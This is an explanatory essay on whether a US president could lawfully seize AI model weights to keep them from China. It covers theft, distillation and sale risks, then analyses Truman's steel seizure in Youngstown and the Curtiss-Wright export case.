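# Can a US President Seize AI Model Weights to Keep Them from a Foreign Adversary?

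## What are model weights, and what would it mean for a president to seize them?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Together with the model's architecture, which determines how the numbers are combined, they make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers. American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the weights of their most capable models, but officials in Washington fear that China will get them. The president could conceivably respond by seizing the weights, which means ordering the government to take possession or control of them whether or not the owner agrees.

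No president has seized model weights. The nearest precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. But that case involved a domestic industry, and American courts have often given presidents more freedom in dealings with foreign states. Lawyers can only argue from precedent about whether that freedom would extend to seizing weights to keep them from China.

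### A file of numbers

Training produces the weights. A developer starts with random numbers, has the model predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, repeating this across trillions of fragments. Further training refines the result. The final numbers can be expensive to produce. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, cites an estimate of up to $400 million for a single large training run in 2024. RAND, a policy research organisation, used the phrase "crown jewels" in its 2024 study of how to protect weights.

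The file that holds a model's weights is small. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit (2-byte) number, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a drive sold in shops. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second can transfer that file in about 27 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes about 44 hours, which is why limits on outgoing traffic are a sensible defence.

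Seizing a mill takes it away from its owner, but copying a weight file leaves the owner's copy in place, where a thief can still steal it. A seizure meant to keep weights from China would therefore have to cover every copy, either by deleting the others or by controlling every machine that holds one.

Seizing the weights would also miss developers' know-how, the techniques they use to train and improve models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compared the theft of weights with the theft of know-how. Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, with no further research, although running it still takes chips. Stolen know-how doesn't include a model, but a rival with enough chips, data and engineers can use it to build several generations of models. Know-how is also found in code, documents and people's heads,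 and can leak in a conversation at a party, so a president could collect every copy of the weights without obtaining what the engineers remember. Weights also lose their edge with time, so a stolen model is worth most in its first months. The same study estimates that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

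### How a model's abilities could reach China

A foreign adversary could get a model's weights or capabilities through a network break-in, an insider, a sale or licence, open publication of the weights, or distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The public evidence is much stronger for distillation than for the other four.

The distiller sends an American model many questions, records the answers (and, where it can get them, the reasoning steps), throws out the bad ones, and trains its own model on the rest. The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have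 extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". American companies do not offer their services in China, so the distillers use resellers that hide the user's identity, proxies known as transfer stations, and premium subscriptions shared by whole teams. Moonshot drew heavily on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, a figure Mahmood repeats, and MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of those exchanges.

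In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on AI. They were concerned less about American models reaching China than about American firms, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, building on cheap Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. They also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their 12 recommendations, which include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

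Seizing the weights would not prevent distillation, which is done by putting questions to a running service and doesn't require the file. If the model still served customers after the seizure, it would give the same answers as before. The government could shut the service down, but ordering the company to cut off the customers in question would be as effective and would not require seizing the weights. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission on China, also found it uncertain whether distillation is illegal under the computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage statutes.

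Seizing weights makes the most sense as a way to prevent theft, but the evidence of theft that writers usually cite consists of attempts, warnings and the loss of other secrets. A Chinese group known as SweetSpecter has tried since at least 2024 to get into OpenAI with targeted phishing emails, according to an OpenAI report that Mahmood cites. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how its systems were designed. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, lists this breach but doesn't attribute it to China or mention any loss of weights. Mahmood also cites a report based on interviews with employees of AI companies, some of whom believed that foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. They may be right, but this is secondhand hearsay, and Mahmood is arguing for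 action.

In the best-known insider case, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the trial judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret counts stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) describes. The stolen pages were valuable, but they concerned chips and the hardware and software of Google's data centres, not model weights. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

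There is at least a plausible motive for going further. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Lohn said China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos model to learn what it could do, because Anthropic had kept the model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, from general release. But Lohn also thought China's incentives were mixed, since its companies compete more on price and reach than on capability, and its leaders distrust foreign models that might contain hidden triggers.

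Government custody would take the weight file away from the company's staff and network, removing some ways to steal it, but would also make the government the target. Hackers have stolen the government's own personnel records, and Chinese hackers have breached the State Department. On the other hand, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies may need government help with some of the measures required to hold off the most capable states. They were writing about know-how, but vetted staff and shielded rooms also protect a weight file.

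A sale or licence is the only route by which weights would reach an adversary with the owner's consent. The large American companies currently block their services in China, Lohn testified, and so does China's firewall. Chinese buyers do lawfully acquire advanced chips in large volumes, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). A president might still fear that a smaller developer, or one close to bankruptcy, would sell its weights. Seizing the weights would prevent the sale, but so would prohibiting it, if the owner obeys the law.

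A foreign adversary can get openly published weights without stealing or buying them. The Cipher Brief notes that the Chinese military already uses American models that their developers released openly. A seizure could stop the next release but could not recall those copies. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that a freely downloadable model from Zhipu (which trades as Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools at about the level of Mythos Preview, a model that had been too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. If rivals catch up that fast by other means, keeping a set of weights from being stolen, sold or published would delay them only by months, though a president may well consider that delay worthwhile.

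### Four things the government might do

People use "seize" for several measures that the law treats quite differently. The mildest is a transfer ban, which lets the owner keep the weights but forbids sending them to named foreign persons or states, or giving those parties access. The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two best models was a transfer ban. The government took possession of nothing, though a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal called the order the most significant incursion by officials into an AI company's operations so far.

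A transfer ban restricts the owner of the weights but doesn't stop thieves. To prevent theft, the government could require companies to run background checks, isolate their networks, limit outgoing traffic, and report breaches. Lohn suggested that the federal cybersecurity agency might issue such directives to AI companies, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways under both Biden and Trump. By the spring of 2026, the government had done less. Congress had told the Pentagon to draw up a security framework for AI, but Mahmood points out that it covers only direct military contractors and has no deadline for taking effect.

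Custody of the weights is where seizure begins. Officials might move the file to a federal facility and delete the company's copies, or leave the servers in place and take over the encryption keys, so that the model runs only when the government allows it. The company would keep its staff, its offices and its other products. It might or might not keep the use of its model. (A security rule can be so strict that it comes to the same thing, for instance if it requires storage in a federal building and an official's permission for every use.)

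Taking over the company is the most far-reaching measure. The government would direct the managers, the data centres and the models still in training. It would also gain access to the staff's know-how, which it would not get by taking the weights file alone, but only for as long as the engineers chose to stay. This measure is also the closest to what Truman did.

### Who holds which power

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in the president and makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces. The president makes treaties with the consent of two thirds of the Senate, appoints ambassadors with the Senate's consent, receives foreign ambassadors, and must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Presidents derive their foreign-affairs power from these clauses, and its extent is disputed. None of the clauses mentions trade or private property.

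Article I gives Congress the power "to regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", which makes it harder for a president to rely on foreign affairs. Selling weights to a Chinese company, or selling it a subscription to use them, is commerce with a foreign nation on any ordinary reading, so it falls within Congress's power even though it is a foreign matter. Theft is less easily described as commerce, so a president would do better to rely on defence in that case.

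Lawyers call a presidential power inherent when the president claims it directly from the Constitution, without relying on a statute. The standard example is recognising a foreign government. Such a power has limits, and an emergency does not by itself create it. The president still has to show that Article II contains it.

The usual test comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the steel case, which the Supreme Court has since adopted. Jackson sorted presidential acts by Congress's position on them. The president's power is greatest when Congress has approved, as when Franklin Roosevelt stopped arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay in 1934 under a resolution Congress had just passed. When Congress has been silent, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is uncertain. Jackson's example was Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right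 to challenge one's detention in court. The president's power is lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had provided other ways of dealing with the problem.

In that last category, Jackson's test allows the president to rely only on "his own constitutional powers minus any constitutional powers of Congress over the matter". The president had little constitutional power of his own to seize steel mills. A president seizing weights bound for China would claim broad powers of his own, and opponents would answer that the foreign commerce clause gives Congress broad powers too.

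Suppose the president has the strongest possible case for seizure. Intelligence officers report that Chinese hackers are inside a developer's network and could have the weights within the hour. The hackers would ignore a transfer ban, and new security rules would take months. The president orders federal officers to take custody of the weights that night. In court, the government's lawyers argue that the aim is to deny a hostile state a weapon, which is the job of a president and commander in chief, and not to run an AI company, settle a labour dispute or maintain the supply of a product. Does that purpose give the president a power that Truman, who wanted to keep a factory running, did not have?

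## Was Truman's steel seizure a purely domestic matter?

Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War so that US troops and allies would not run short of weapons. Lawyers who want to limit *Youngstown*, the case over the seizure, nevertheless call it a domestic one. John Yoo, who wrote the Justice Department's August 2002 memo on torture, left *Youngstown* out of it and later said that the case could be distinguished because it was "domestic". In *A "Domestic" Case?*, Griffin (2008) questioned how the case could be limited that way, since Truman had justified the seizure by the war.

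A president who seized weights would need a better distinction than Yoo's. If the justices considered a foreign war in 1952 and still ruled against Truman, a foreign purpose alone doesn't distinguish seizing weights from seizing steel mills.

### The strike and the seizure

The steelworkers' contracts ran out on December 31, 1951, and their union threatened to strike. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend a settlement but not impose one, and the union kept its members at work while the Board deliberated. In March 1952 the Board recommended increases in pay and benefits, worth 26 cents an hour by one count, and a rule that every worker must join the union. The union accepted but the companies refused, so the union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

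A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, directing Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills and run them. The companies' lawyer, John W. Davis, said in the oral argument in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that the list attached to the order named 85 companies. Sawyer made the companies' presidents his operating managers and told them to fly the American flag over the premises. The companies could keep collecting money and paying dividends unless Sawyer decided otherwise, but he could now set wages and working conditions, which were the subject of the dispute.

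Truman reported the steel seizure to Congress the morning after he ordered it. He called government operation of the mills "thoroughly distasteful" and acknowledged that Congress might prefer another course. Twelve days later he wrote again to say that Congress could reject what he had done. Congress took no action.

The companies sued, and on April 30 a federal judge in Washington, David Pine, issued an injunction against the seizure. An appeals court suspended the injunction the same day. When the Supreme Court took the case, it left the mills in Sawyer's hands but barred him from changing anyone's terms of employment before it ruled. It heard the case on May 12 and 13 and ruled against Truman, six to three, on June 2.

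All six justices in the Supreme Court's majority wrote opinions in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion of the Court. Four others joined it but added their own reasons, and Justice Tom Clark agreed only with the result. Lawyers have argued ever since about which reasons count.

### The war in the government's case

Only two of the nine recitals that open Truman's order describe the labour dispute. Truman began with the national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950, then cited the "deadly combat" in Korea, the American forces defending the "Atlantic Community", the allies who relied on American weapons, and the atomic energy programme. He mentioned the civilian economy as something military strength depended on.

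The government's evidence was also largely military. Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett swore that 84 per cent of the country's output of certain alloy steels went into military goods. Thirty-five per cent of another form of steel went into ammunition, and 80 per cent of that ammunition was going to Korea. The companies did not dispute these figures.

The government's lawyers argued that Truman had sent troops to Korea on his own constitutional authority, and that because the troops' safety depended on steel, the same authority let him secure it. Justice Jackson quoted this argument in order to reject it. A president seizing model weights would make a similar argument, citing Chinese theft instead of a shortage of shells.

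Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with Justices Reed and Minton, spent several pages on the country's foreign commitments before turning to the law. He cited the United Nations Charter, which the Senate had approved by 89 votes to 2, the North Atlantic Treaty, new security treaties in the Pacific, aid to Greece and Turkey, and the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Western Europe. American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea. Since the war began, Congress had appropriated $130 billion for American defence and military aid to allies, and the allies' arms factories depended on American steel.

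Vinson argued in dissent that Congress had enacted programmes to arm the country and its allies and to hold down prices, that a steel shutdown would wreck them, and that the president's duty to see the laws faithfully executed allowed him to save them until Congress could act. This theory is narrower than a claim that the president may take property whenever foreign policy calls for it, and Vinson stressed that Truman was not acting "solely on the basis of his own notions of the public welfare". A president who seized model weights could use Vinson's argument, which the majority rejected, only by naming laws that a theft of the weights would defeat.

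The war was therefore an issue throughout the case, from Truman's order through the dissent. Many accounts still call the case domestic, which is reasonable if the label refers to what Truman seized and who was in the dispute. Teaching American History's classroom edition of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* calls the case a test of the president's "domestic powers during wartime", a phrase that covers both the domestic seizure and the war.

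Some defenders of presidential war power deny that *Youngstown* is a foreign-affairs case, according to *The steel seizure case*, an essay on the courts and the war power. They treat it as a case about taking private property without due process. That reading may help a president who wants to send troops abroad or hold foreign prisoners, but it doesn't help one who wants to take an American company's weights, because the weights are also private property.

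### The laws Truman passed over

Truman had three statutes to choose from, apart from the mediation that had already failed.

| Statute | What it let the president do | What Truman did |
|---|---|---|
| Taft-Hartley Act (1947) | Appoint a board of inquiry, ask a court to halt a strike for up to 80 days, then report to Congress | Left it unused, arguing that the union had already delayed its strike for 99 days |
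| Selective Service Act (1948) | Place compulsory orders for military goods and seize any plant that refused or failed to fill them | Placed no such orders with the mills |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Requisition equipment, and acquire land and buildings by compulsory purchase | Began no proceedings, because his lawyers thought the procedure too slow |

The complaint about slowness was weak. Clark pointed out that in September 1918 the army had served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania enamelling company and seized its plant the same day. The government never explained why it could not have done the same in 1952. Davis told the justices that in a recent longshoremen's strike the whole Taft-Hartley procedure, from appointing the board to obtaining the injunction, had taken four days.

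Congress had also considered giving presidents the power Truman claimed. The wartime law that let presidents seize strike-bound plants had lapsed by 1947, when Congress was writing the Taft-Hartley Act. The House rejected, by more than three to one, an amendment that would have let the president seize plants where a stoppage endangered public health or security. Senator Robert Taft explained that if a true emergency came, Congress could pass a law for that emergency alone.

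Vinson replied, correctly, that no statute's text prohibited the seizure. Congress had declined to grant the power but had not forbidden its use, and Vinson thought that lawmakers who had authorised seizures in less urgent cases could hardly have meant to rule them out in this one. Justice Felix Frankfurter answered that Congress had authorised seizures at least 16 times since 1916, each time limiting the occasion, the duration or the method. He reasoned that so careful a legislature would not have left the president the same power without limits, and he treated the 1947 vote as equivalent to a statute forbidding seizure.

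Much of the case depends on this disagreement. Many judges today put less weight on rejected amendments than Frankfurter did, so a modern president might do better than Truman if opponents could point only to a failed bill. Opponents would have a stronger case if they found a statute that sets out how the government may keep a technology from an adversary and omits seizure.

### How the six justices answered

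Black gave the war the least attention and did not discuss the treaties. The government had cited decisions upholding broad powers for commanders in a theatre of war. Black replied that, however far the idea of a "theater of war" might expand, it could not cover taking private property to keep labour disputes from stopping production, which was a job for lawmakers. He added that Truman's order, like a statute, gave reasons for a policy, announced the policy, and authorised an official to make further rules to carry it out.

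On this reasoning, the president's motive hardly matters. An order that cited Chinese hackers in its preamble and directed the commerce secretary to take custody of model weights would have the same form as Truman's. A president's lawyers would answer that Black's sentence about military power covered only labour disputes, and that Frankfurter, though he joined Black's opinion, called the separation of powers "more complicated and flexible" than Black had made it sound.

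Frankfurter did discuss Korea, but he wrote that the war might show, at most, that it would have been wise to give the president more authority. Needing a new law does not put one into effect. He also noted that the Solicitor General, who argued the government's case, had said the government was not relying on the powers that come with a declared war.

Justice Frankfurter's concurrence is the main source of the idea of historical gloss, which holds that a long presidential practice, known to Congress and unchallenged, helps settle what the Constitution allows. He cited an earlier case in which presidents had withdrawn public land from sale 252 times over 80 years. He could find only three seizures of private industry comparable to Truman's, made without a statute or a declared war, all between June and December 1941, and there are no such precedents for model weights.

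Frankfurter expressly declined to consider a seizure for a short, fixed period that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Truman's order had no expiry date. It ran until Sawyer judged it no longer needed, so when Congress did nothing, the government kept the mills. Frankfurter's opinion therefore leaves open whether a president could take custody of weights for, say, 30 days, with their return guaranteed unless Congress voted otherwise.

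Justice Harold Burton's opinion rested on the procedures Congress had prescribed and the seizure power it had kept for itself. He added that the situation created by the steel strike was "not comparable to that of an imminent invasion or threatened attack", and that the Court was not deciding what a president could do in such a catastrophe. Burton evidently did not think that the Korean War, already under way on another continent, amounted to a threatened attack on the United States.

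Clark accepted broader presidential power than anyone else in the majority. He believed that the Constitution gives presidents extensive authority in a grave national emergency, whether it is called inherent, implied or something else. But he also believed that presidents must follow any procedures Congress has laid down for a type of crisis, a rule he took from *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 case about a ship seized at sea. He voted against Truman because of the statutes in the table. Without them, he wrote, the president's power would depend on how serious the situation was.

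Justice William Douglas argued that seizing a plant, even for a week, is a taking under the Fifth Amendment, so the government must pay for it. Only Congress can raise the money, so he concluded that only Congress can authorise the seizure or ratify it afterwards. This argument doesn't depend on the purpose of the seizure, so it would apply even if the purpose were foreign, although Douglas did put wartime seizures in the course of military operations "in a different category". Vinson replied that the Fifth Amendment guarantees the owner payment and therefore doesn't bar the taking. Douglas's objection would be awkward for a seizure of weights, because a court would have to put a price on a frontier model, and the bill could run to billions.

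The opinions leave presidents more power than the vote suggests. Clark and the three dissenters accepted some emergency power without a statute, and Burton and Frankfurter left particular cases open. Black and Douglas came closest to requiring a statute in every case. But Black's opinion had the support of five justices, including Black himself, so a lower court could not ignore it just because some of them had qualified it.

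### Force turned outward, force turned inward

Jackson's opinion deserves separate treatment because it contains both the best sentence for a president who seizes weights and some of the worst.

Justice Jackson would give the president, as commander in chief, "the widest latitude of interpretation" in commanding the nation's forces when they are "turned against the outside world for the security of our society". He would allow no such latitude when a president turns that power inward because of a lawful economic struggle between industry and labour.

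A president's lawyers would argue that a weights seizure falls on the outward side of Jackson's distinction, because the order is meant to defeat Chinese intelligence officers. They would add that his inward example, a lawful economic struggle between industry and labor, doesn't fit, because there is no strike or wage dispute and the break-in is illegal.

But Jackson was writing about where the force is used. Disabling the hackers' servers in China would turn American power against the outside world. Sending federal officers into a data centre in Virginia to take an American company's file would turn it inward, whatever the reason. Truman also had a foreign reason for seizing the steel mills, and Jackson considered it at length. A few lines after the passage on outward force, he denied that a military commander may, without support from law, seize property because it is important "or even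 essential" to the armed forces. He also cited the Third Amendment, under which the government cannot quarter soldiers in private houses even in wartime except as the law prescribes. If the army needs a statute to house soldiers in a private home during a war, it is hard to see why the president would not need one to take a company's most valuable asset.

Jackson worried most about the government's use of the troops in Korea to justify the seizure. He could think of no doctrine more "sinister and alarming" than one that let a president, whose conduct of foreign affairs is largely uncontrolled, gain control over the country's internal affairs by committing its forces to "some foreign venture". His objection seems to apply almost directly to the claim that the foreign-affairs power covers seizing model weights. The president largely decides which states to treat as adversaries and what the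 intelligence shows. If those decisions also gave him the power to take American property, he could expand his domestic authority by changing his foreign policy.

A fair reply is that Jackson objected to a president who creates a foreign commitment and then draws power from it. Truman chose to send the troops, but a president doesn't choose to have Chinese hackers break into a developer's network. This reply is strongest when the government can prove a specific intrusion, and much weaker when the threat is a general rivalry over AI, which American policy has helped to shape.

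Vinson cited an earlier seizure that Jackson had defended as attorney general. In June 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt seized a California aircraft plant where a strike had stopped work. Jackson answered that the plant was under binding contract to the government and full of government property, that its owners had all but consented, and that the seizure fitted a statute then in force. He added that his "earlier partisan advocacy" should not bind him as a judge. Most of these distinctions would count against a president seizing weights, unless the developer had asked for help or held the model under a government contract.

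### A weight file in place of a mill

Like the steel mills in 1952, the weights would usually belong to an American company and be inside the United States. Neither fact helps the president. Jackson recalled that in 1941 ships from countries Hitler had overrun were stranded in American harbours when the government badly needed shipping. Roosevelt asked Congress for authority to take them, and Congress gave it. A modern president would have trouble explaining why he could take an American company's files without a statute when Roosevelt sought one to take foreigners' ships during a world crisis. Roosevelt's request isn't conclusive, because a president may ask Congress only out of prudence. Woodrow Wilson once asked it to approve the arming of merchant ships while saying that he no doubt had the power already.

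The source of the threat differs between the two cases, and the opinions give that difference some weight. American workers caused the steel emergency by preparing to strike, which was legal, whereas foreign agents would cause the weights emergency by committing a crime. Burton's exception for a threatened attack might cover that crime if a court accepted that stealing a model able to break into computer networks is like an attack. But in 1952 people would have taken "attack" to mean something like bombing, and a judge might well say that stealing a weapon is not the same as using it, particularly if the thief would still need chips and time to use it.

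Whether Congress has time to act also matters. Frankfurter thought that industrial shutdowns give Congress enough warning, and the steel dispute had been building for months. Congress could not act in time in the case that ended the last section, where hackers were an hour from the weights. But the general danger is already known. RAND published its study of how to protect weights in 2024, and a court could ask why successive presidents had not obtained a seizure law in the meantime. Only the particular intrusion would be unexpected, which is an argument for a seizure that lasts only as long as it takes to deal with it.

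The order's purpose also differs from Truman's, in a way that helps the president. Truman wanted to keep steel production going. Jackson answered that the Constitution gives Congress the power to "raise and support Armies", so supplying them is Congress's job first. That answer does not obviously apply to an order meant to keep something from an enemy. Even Davis, arguing for the steel companies, conceded that generals may destroy bridges to stop a pursuing enemy or level buildings in the line of fire, and a president could describe deleting a weight file in the same terms. But Davis's examples all came from the battlefield, and he insisted that the danger be immediate and leave no time for any other remedy. He drew this standard from an 1872 decision about river steamers that the army took during the Civil War. A president might meet it if hackers were an hour from stealing the weights,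 but a report that China would like to have them would fall far short.

In both cases the burden falls on the American owner. Sawyer's possession of the mills left managers in place and steel on sale, whereas government custody of weights might stop a company from offering its best product at all. The company would, however, keep the rest of its business and the power to set its own wages. None of the opinions in the steel case depends on how heavy the owner's burden was. Douglas thought that even a brief taking required payment, and Jackson complained that under Truman's theory the owners could not know what rights they had left. China would lose an opportunity, but the order would not bind anyone there, which is the main reason it is hard to describe a weights seizure as an action directed abroad.

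If the danger is a sale rather than a theft, the president would be stopping an American owner from doing business, perhaps lawfully, with a foreign buyer. There would be no hackers to treat as attackers, and the exceptions that Burton and Davis allowed would be of little use. But the transaction would cross the border, unlike the sale of steel to an American arms factory. The leading precedent on presidential power over such transactions is *Curtiss-Wright*, and Jackson pointed out in a footnote that Congress had authorised the president's action in that case.

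## Can a president block exports to a foreign state without a statute?

A president who wanted to stop a shipment of weights to China without a statute would begin with the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). The Court let prosecutors try a company for selling guns to a foreign army. Justice George Sutherland's opinion also described a presidential power over foreign relations that needs no act of Congress, and government lawyers have relied on that description ever since. Harold Koh, a law professor at Yale, sums up their argument as "Curtiss-Wright so I'm right". The line appears in *Trump's Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown 'Gloss' Idea* (2026), a Bloomberg Government opinion column by Franklin Rosenblatt, a former army lawyer.

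But Congress had authorised the embargo in *Curtiss-Wright*, so the decision can't establish what a president may do alone. The president's lawyers would have to show what earlier presidents did without a statute. Their best examples are the telegraph cables that presidents admitted or kept out between 1869 and 1921, and the private wireless stations that Woodrow Wilson closed or took over while the United States was still neutral in the First World War. These examples give some support to a transfer ban and very little to a seizure.

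### Fifteen machine guns

Bolivia and Paraguay went to war in 1932 over the Chaco, a lowland region between them. On May 28, 1934, Congress passed a joint resolution, which has the force of a statute, allowing the president to ban arms sales to both countries. He first had to find that a ban might help restore peace, consult other governments in the Americas, and secure their cooperation. Once he proclaimed the ban, anyone who sold arms in the United States to either side faced a fine of up to $10,000 or two years in prison. Franklin Roosevelt issued the proclamation the same day, citing only the authority "conferred in me by the said joint resolution".

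In January 1936 a federal indictment accused the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation and others of conspiring to sell 15 machine guns to Bolivia, starting the day after the proclamation. The defendants answered that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the president, because he alone decided whether a ban would do any good, when it would start and end, and who would be exempt. The defence was promising at the time. The Supreme Court had recently ruled against New Deal legislation in two cases about delegated power, as Lofgren points out in the encyclopedia entry *Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation, United States v. 299 U.S. 304 (1936)*. The trial judge agreed with the defendants and dismissed the charge.

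The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, with only Justice James McReynolds disagreeing. Sutherland declined to say whether Congress could have delegated so much power over a domestic matter. He wrote that it could do so here because the resolution's whole aim was to affect "a situation entirely external to the United States". The holding, the part of a decision that binds later courts, is that Congress may give the president more discretion in foreign affairs than it could perhaps give him at home.

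Part of this reasoning would help a president who wanted to control weights. The crime was a sale inside the United States by an American company, yet Sutherland treated the matter as external because of its purpose. In the steel case, Justice Jackson asked where the president was using force, and on that test an order to an American company looks domestic. Sutherland's test favors the president more, but he used it only to decide how much power Congress could give the president. The embargo also banned only transfers, so Curtiss-Wright could keep its machine guns or sell them to almost anyone else.

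### The "sole organ" passage

Sutherland also explained, though he did not need to, where power over foreign affairs comes from. Before 1776, he wrote, the British Crown held the powers of war, peace and diplomacy for all the colonies. At independence those powers passed to the colonies as a unit, so the separate states never had them and could not give them away in the Constitution. He concluded that the federal government would have had these powers even if the Constitution had not mentioned them.

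Sutherland added that, within that government, only the president speaks and listens for the nation. He quoted John Marshall, who told the House of Representatives in 1800 that the president is "the sole organ of the nation in its external relations". Sutherland concluded that Roosevelt had both the authority Congress had given him and a "plenary and exclusive power" of his own, which "does not require as a basis for its exercise an act of Congress".

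This passage is dictum, meaning the judge did not need it to decide the case. Later courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. Sutherland himself wrote that the Court was dealing with an authority from Congress "plus" the president's own power, and that the president must use that power in subordination to the Constitution.

Government lawyers soon dropped both qualifications. In November 1937, the Justice Department (1937) opened a memorandum to the attorney general on the president's powers with Sutherland's sentence. The quotation replaces his reference to the authority from Congress with an ellipsis and ends before the clause about the Constitution, so it reads like a ruling that the president can act alone.

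Jackson objected to that reading in a footnote to his 1952 opinion. He wrote that *Curtiss-Wright* was about a president's right to act under a statute, and that much of Sutherland's opinion was dictum. He thought Sutherland had at most hinted that a president might act in foreign affairs without Congress, but not that one might act against it.

Historians have attacked the story about 1776. Charles Lofgren, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, reexamined it in a 1973 article and found little support for it in what Americans of the period believed. Sutherland's account is also hard to reconcile with the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. Under the Articles, each state kept its "sovereignty, freedom, and independence" and every power it had not expressly delegated, and the states expressly delegated war and diplomacy. But the Continental Congress was already conducting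 both before the Articles took effect, which gives Sutherland's account some support.

Even if Sutherland's history were right, it would show only that the federal government holds the powers of a sovereign state. Congress is part of that government, and the history does not explain why the president should hold those powers instead. For that, Sutherland relied on Marshall's speech.

*Presidential Inherent Power* (Fisher, 2007) recounts that Marshall was defending President John Adams, who had handed over to Britain a sailor whom the British accused of murder, as the Jay Treaty of 1794 required. Adams's opponents in the House said that he had interfered with the courts. Marshall replied that a foreign government could address such a demand only to the president, and that the president had to carry out the treaty because it was law. Marshall was therefore defending the execution of a policy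 that the Senate had approved, and did not claim that the president could make policy alone. As chief justice, he later wrote *Little v. Barreme*, the decision about a captured ship that Justice Clark used against Truman.

Sutherland's practical reasons for treating foreign affairs differently defend the opinion better than his history does. The president has diplomats and confidential sources, and some of what they learn must stay secret. Circumstances abroad change after a statute passes. The arms embargo depended on talks with other governments in the Americas, which Congress could not conduct. Sutherland also noted that Congress had long recognised the difference in its own requests for information. It directed other departments to supply documents but asked the State Department for them only "if not incompatible with the public interest".

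None of this depends on who was sovereign in 1776, and much of it is plainly true. A president would probably learn of a Chinese break-in at an AI company well before Congress did, and might be unable to explain publicly how he knew. But these are mainly reasons for Congress to write flexible laws, which the Court held it could do. They justify a president acting without a law only until Congress has had time to act. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court declined to read the "sole organ" passage broadly.

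The precedents Sutherland cited weaken the case for a president who has no statute. To show that Congress could delegate freely, he cited more than a century of acts that let presidents start, suspend or lift embargoes. In 1794 Congress allowed George Washington to hold all ships in port whenever he thought public safety required it. In 1898 it allowed William McKinley to ban exports of coal and other war material at his discretion. In 1912 it allowed William Howard Taft to cut off arms to any American country where they were promoting internal violence. Sutherland called this an "unbroken legislative practice". If presidents could have imposed embargoes on their own, Congress would have had much less reason to pass these laws, although it may sometimes have wanted only to remove doubt about the president's power.

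The statute in *Curtiss-Wright* also created a crime, which no president can do. Federal prosecutors can charge only offences that Congress has defined. If Roosevelt had banned the sale on his own authority, he could have sent officers to stop the crates at the dock, but he could not have put anyone on trial for disobeying him. A president who banned a transfer of weights without a statute could not prosecute violators either, so he would have to stop the transfer physically or ask a judge to forbid it. The Wilson administration tried both against a telegraph company in 1920.

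### How a practice becomes law

In the steel case, Justice Frankfurter wrote that presidents' past conduct can count as a gloss on the Constitution only if it is "a systematic, unbroken, executive practice" that Congress has known about for a long time and that nobody has challenged. The reasoning depends on consent. If presidents openly do the same thing for decades and Congress, which could stop them, does not, a court may infer that both branches understand the Constitution to allow it. A single episode may have been a mistake that nobody bothered to correct. Congress can't consent to what it doesn't know about, and if people objected at the time, its silence may mean only that it could not agree on a response.

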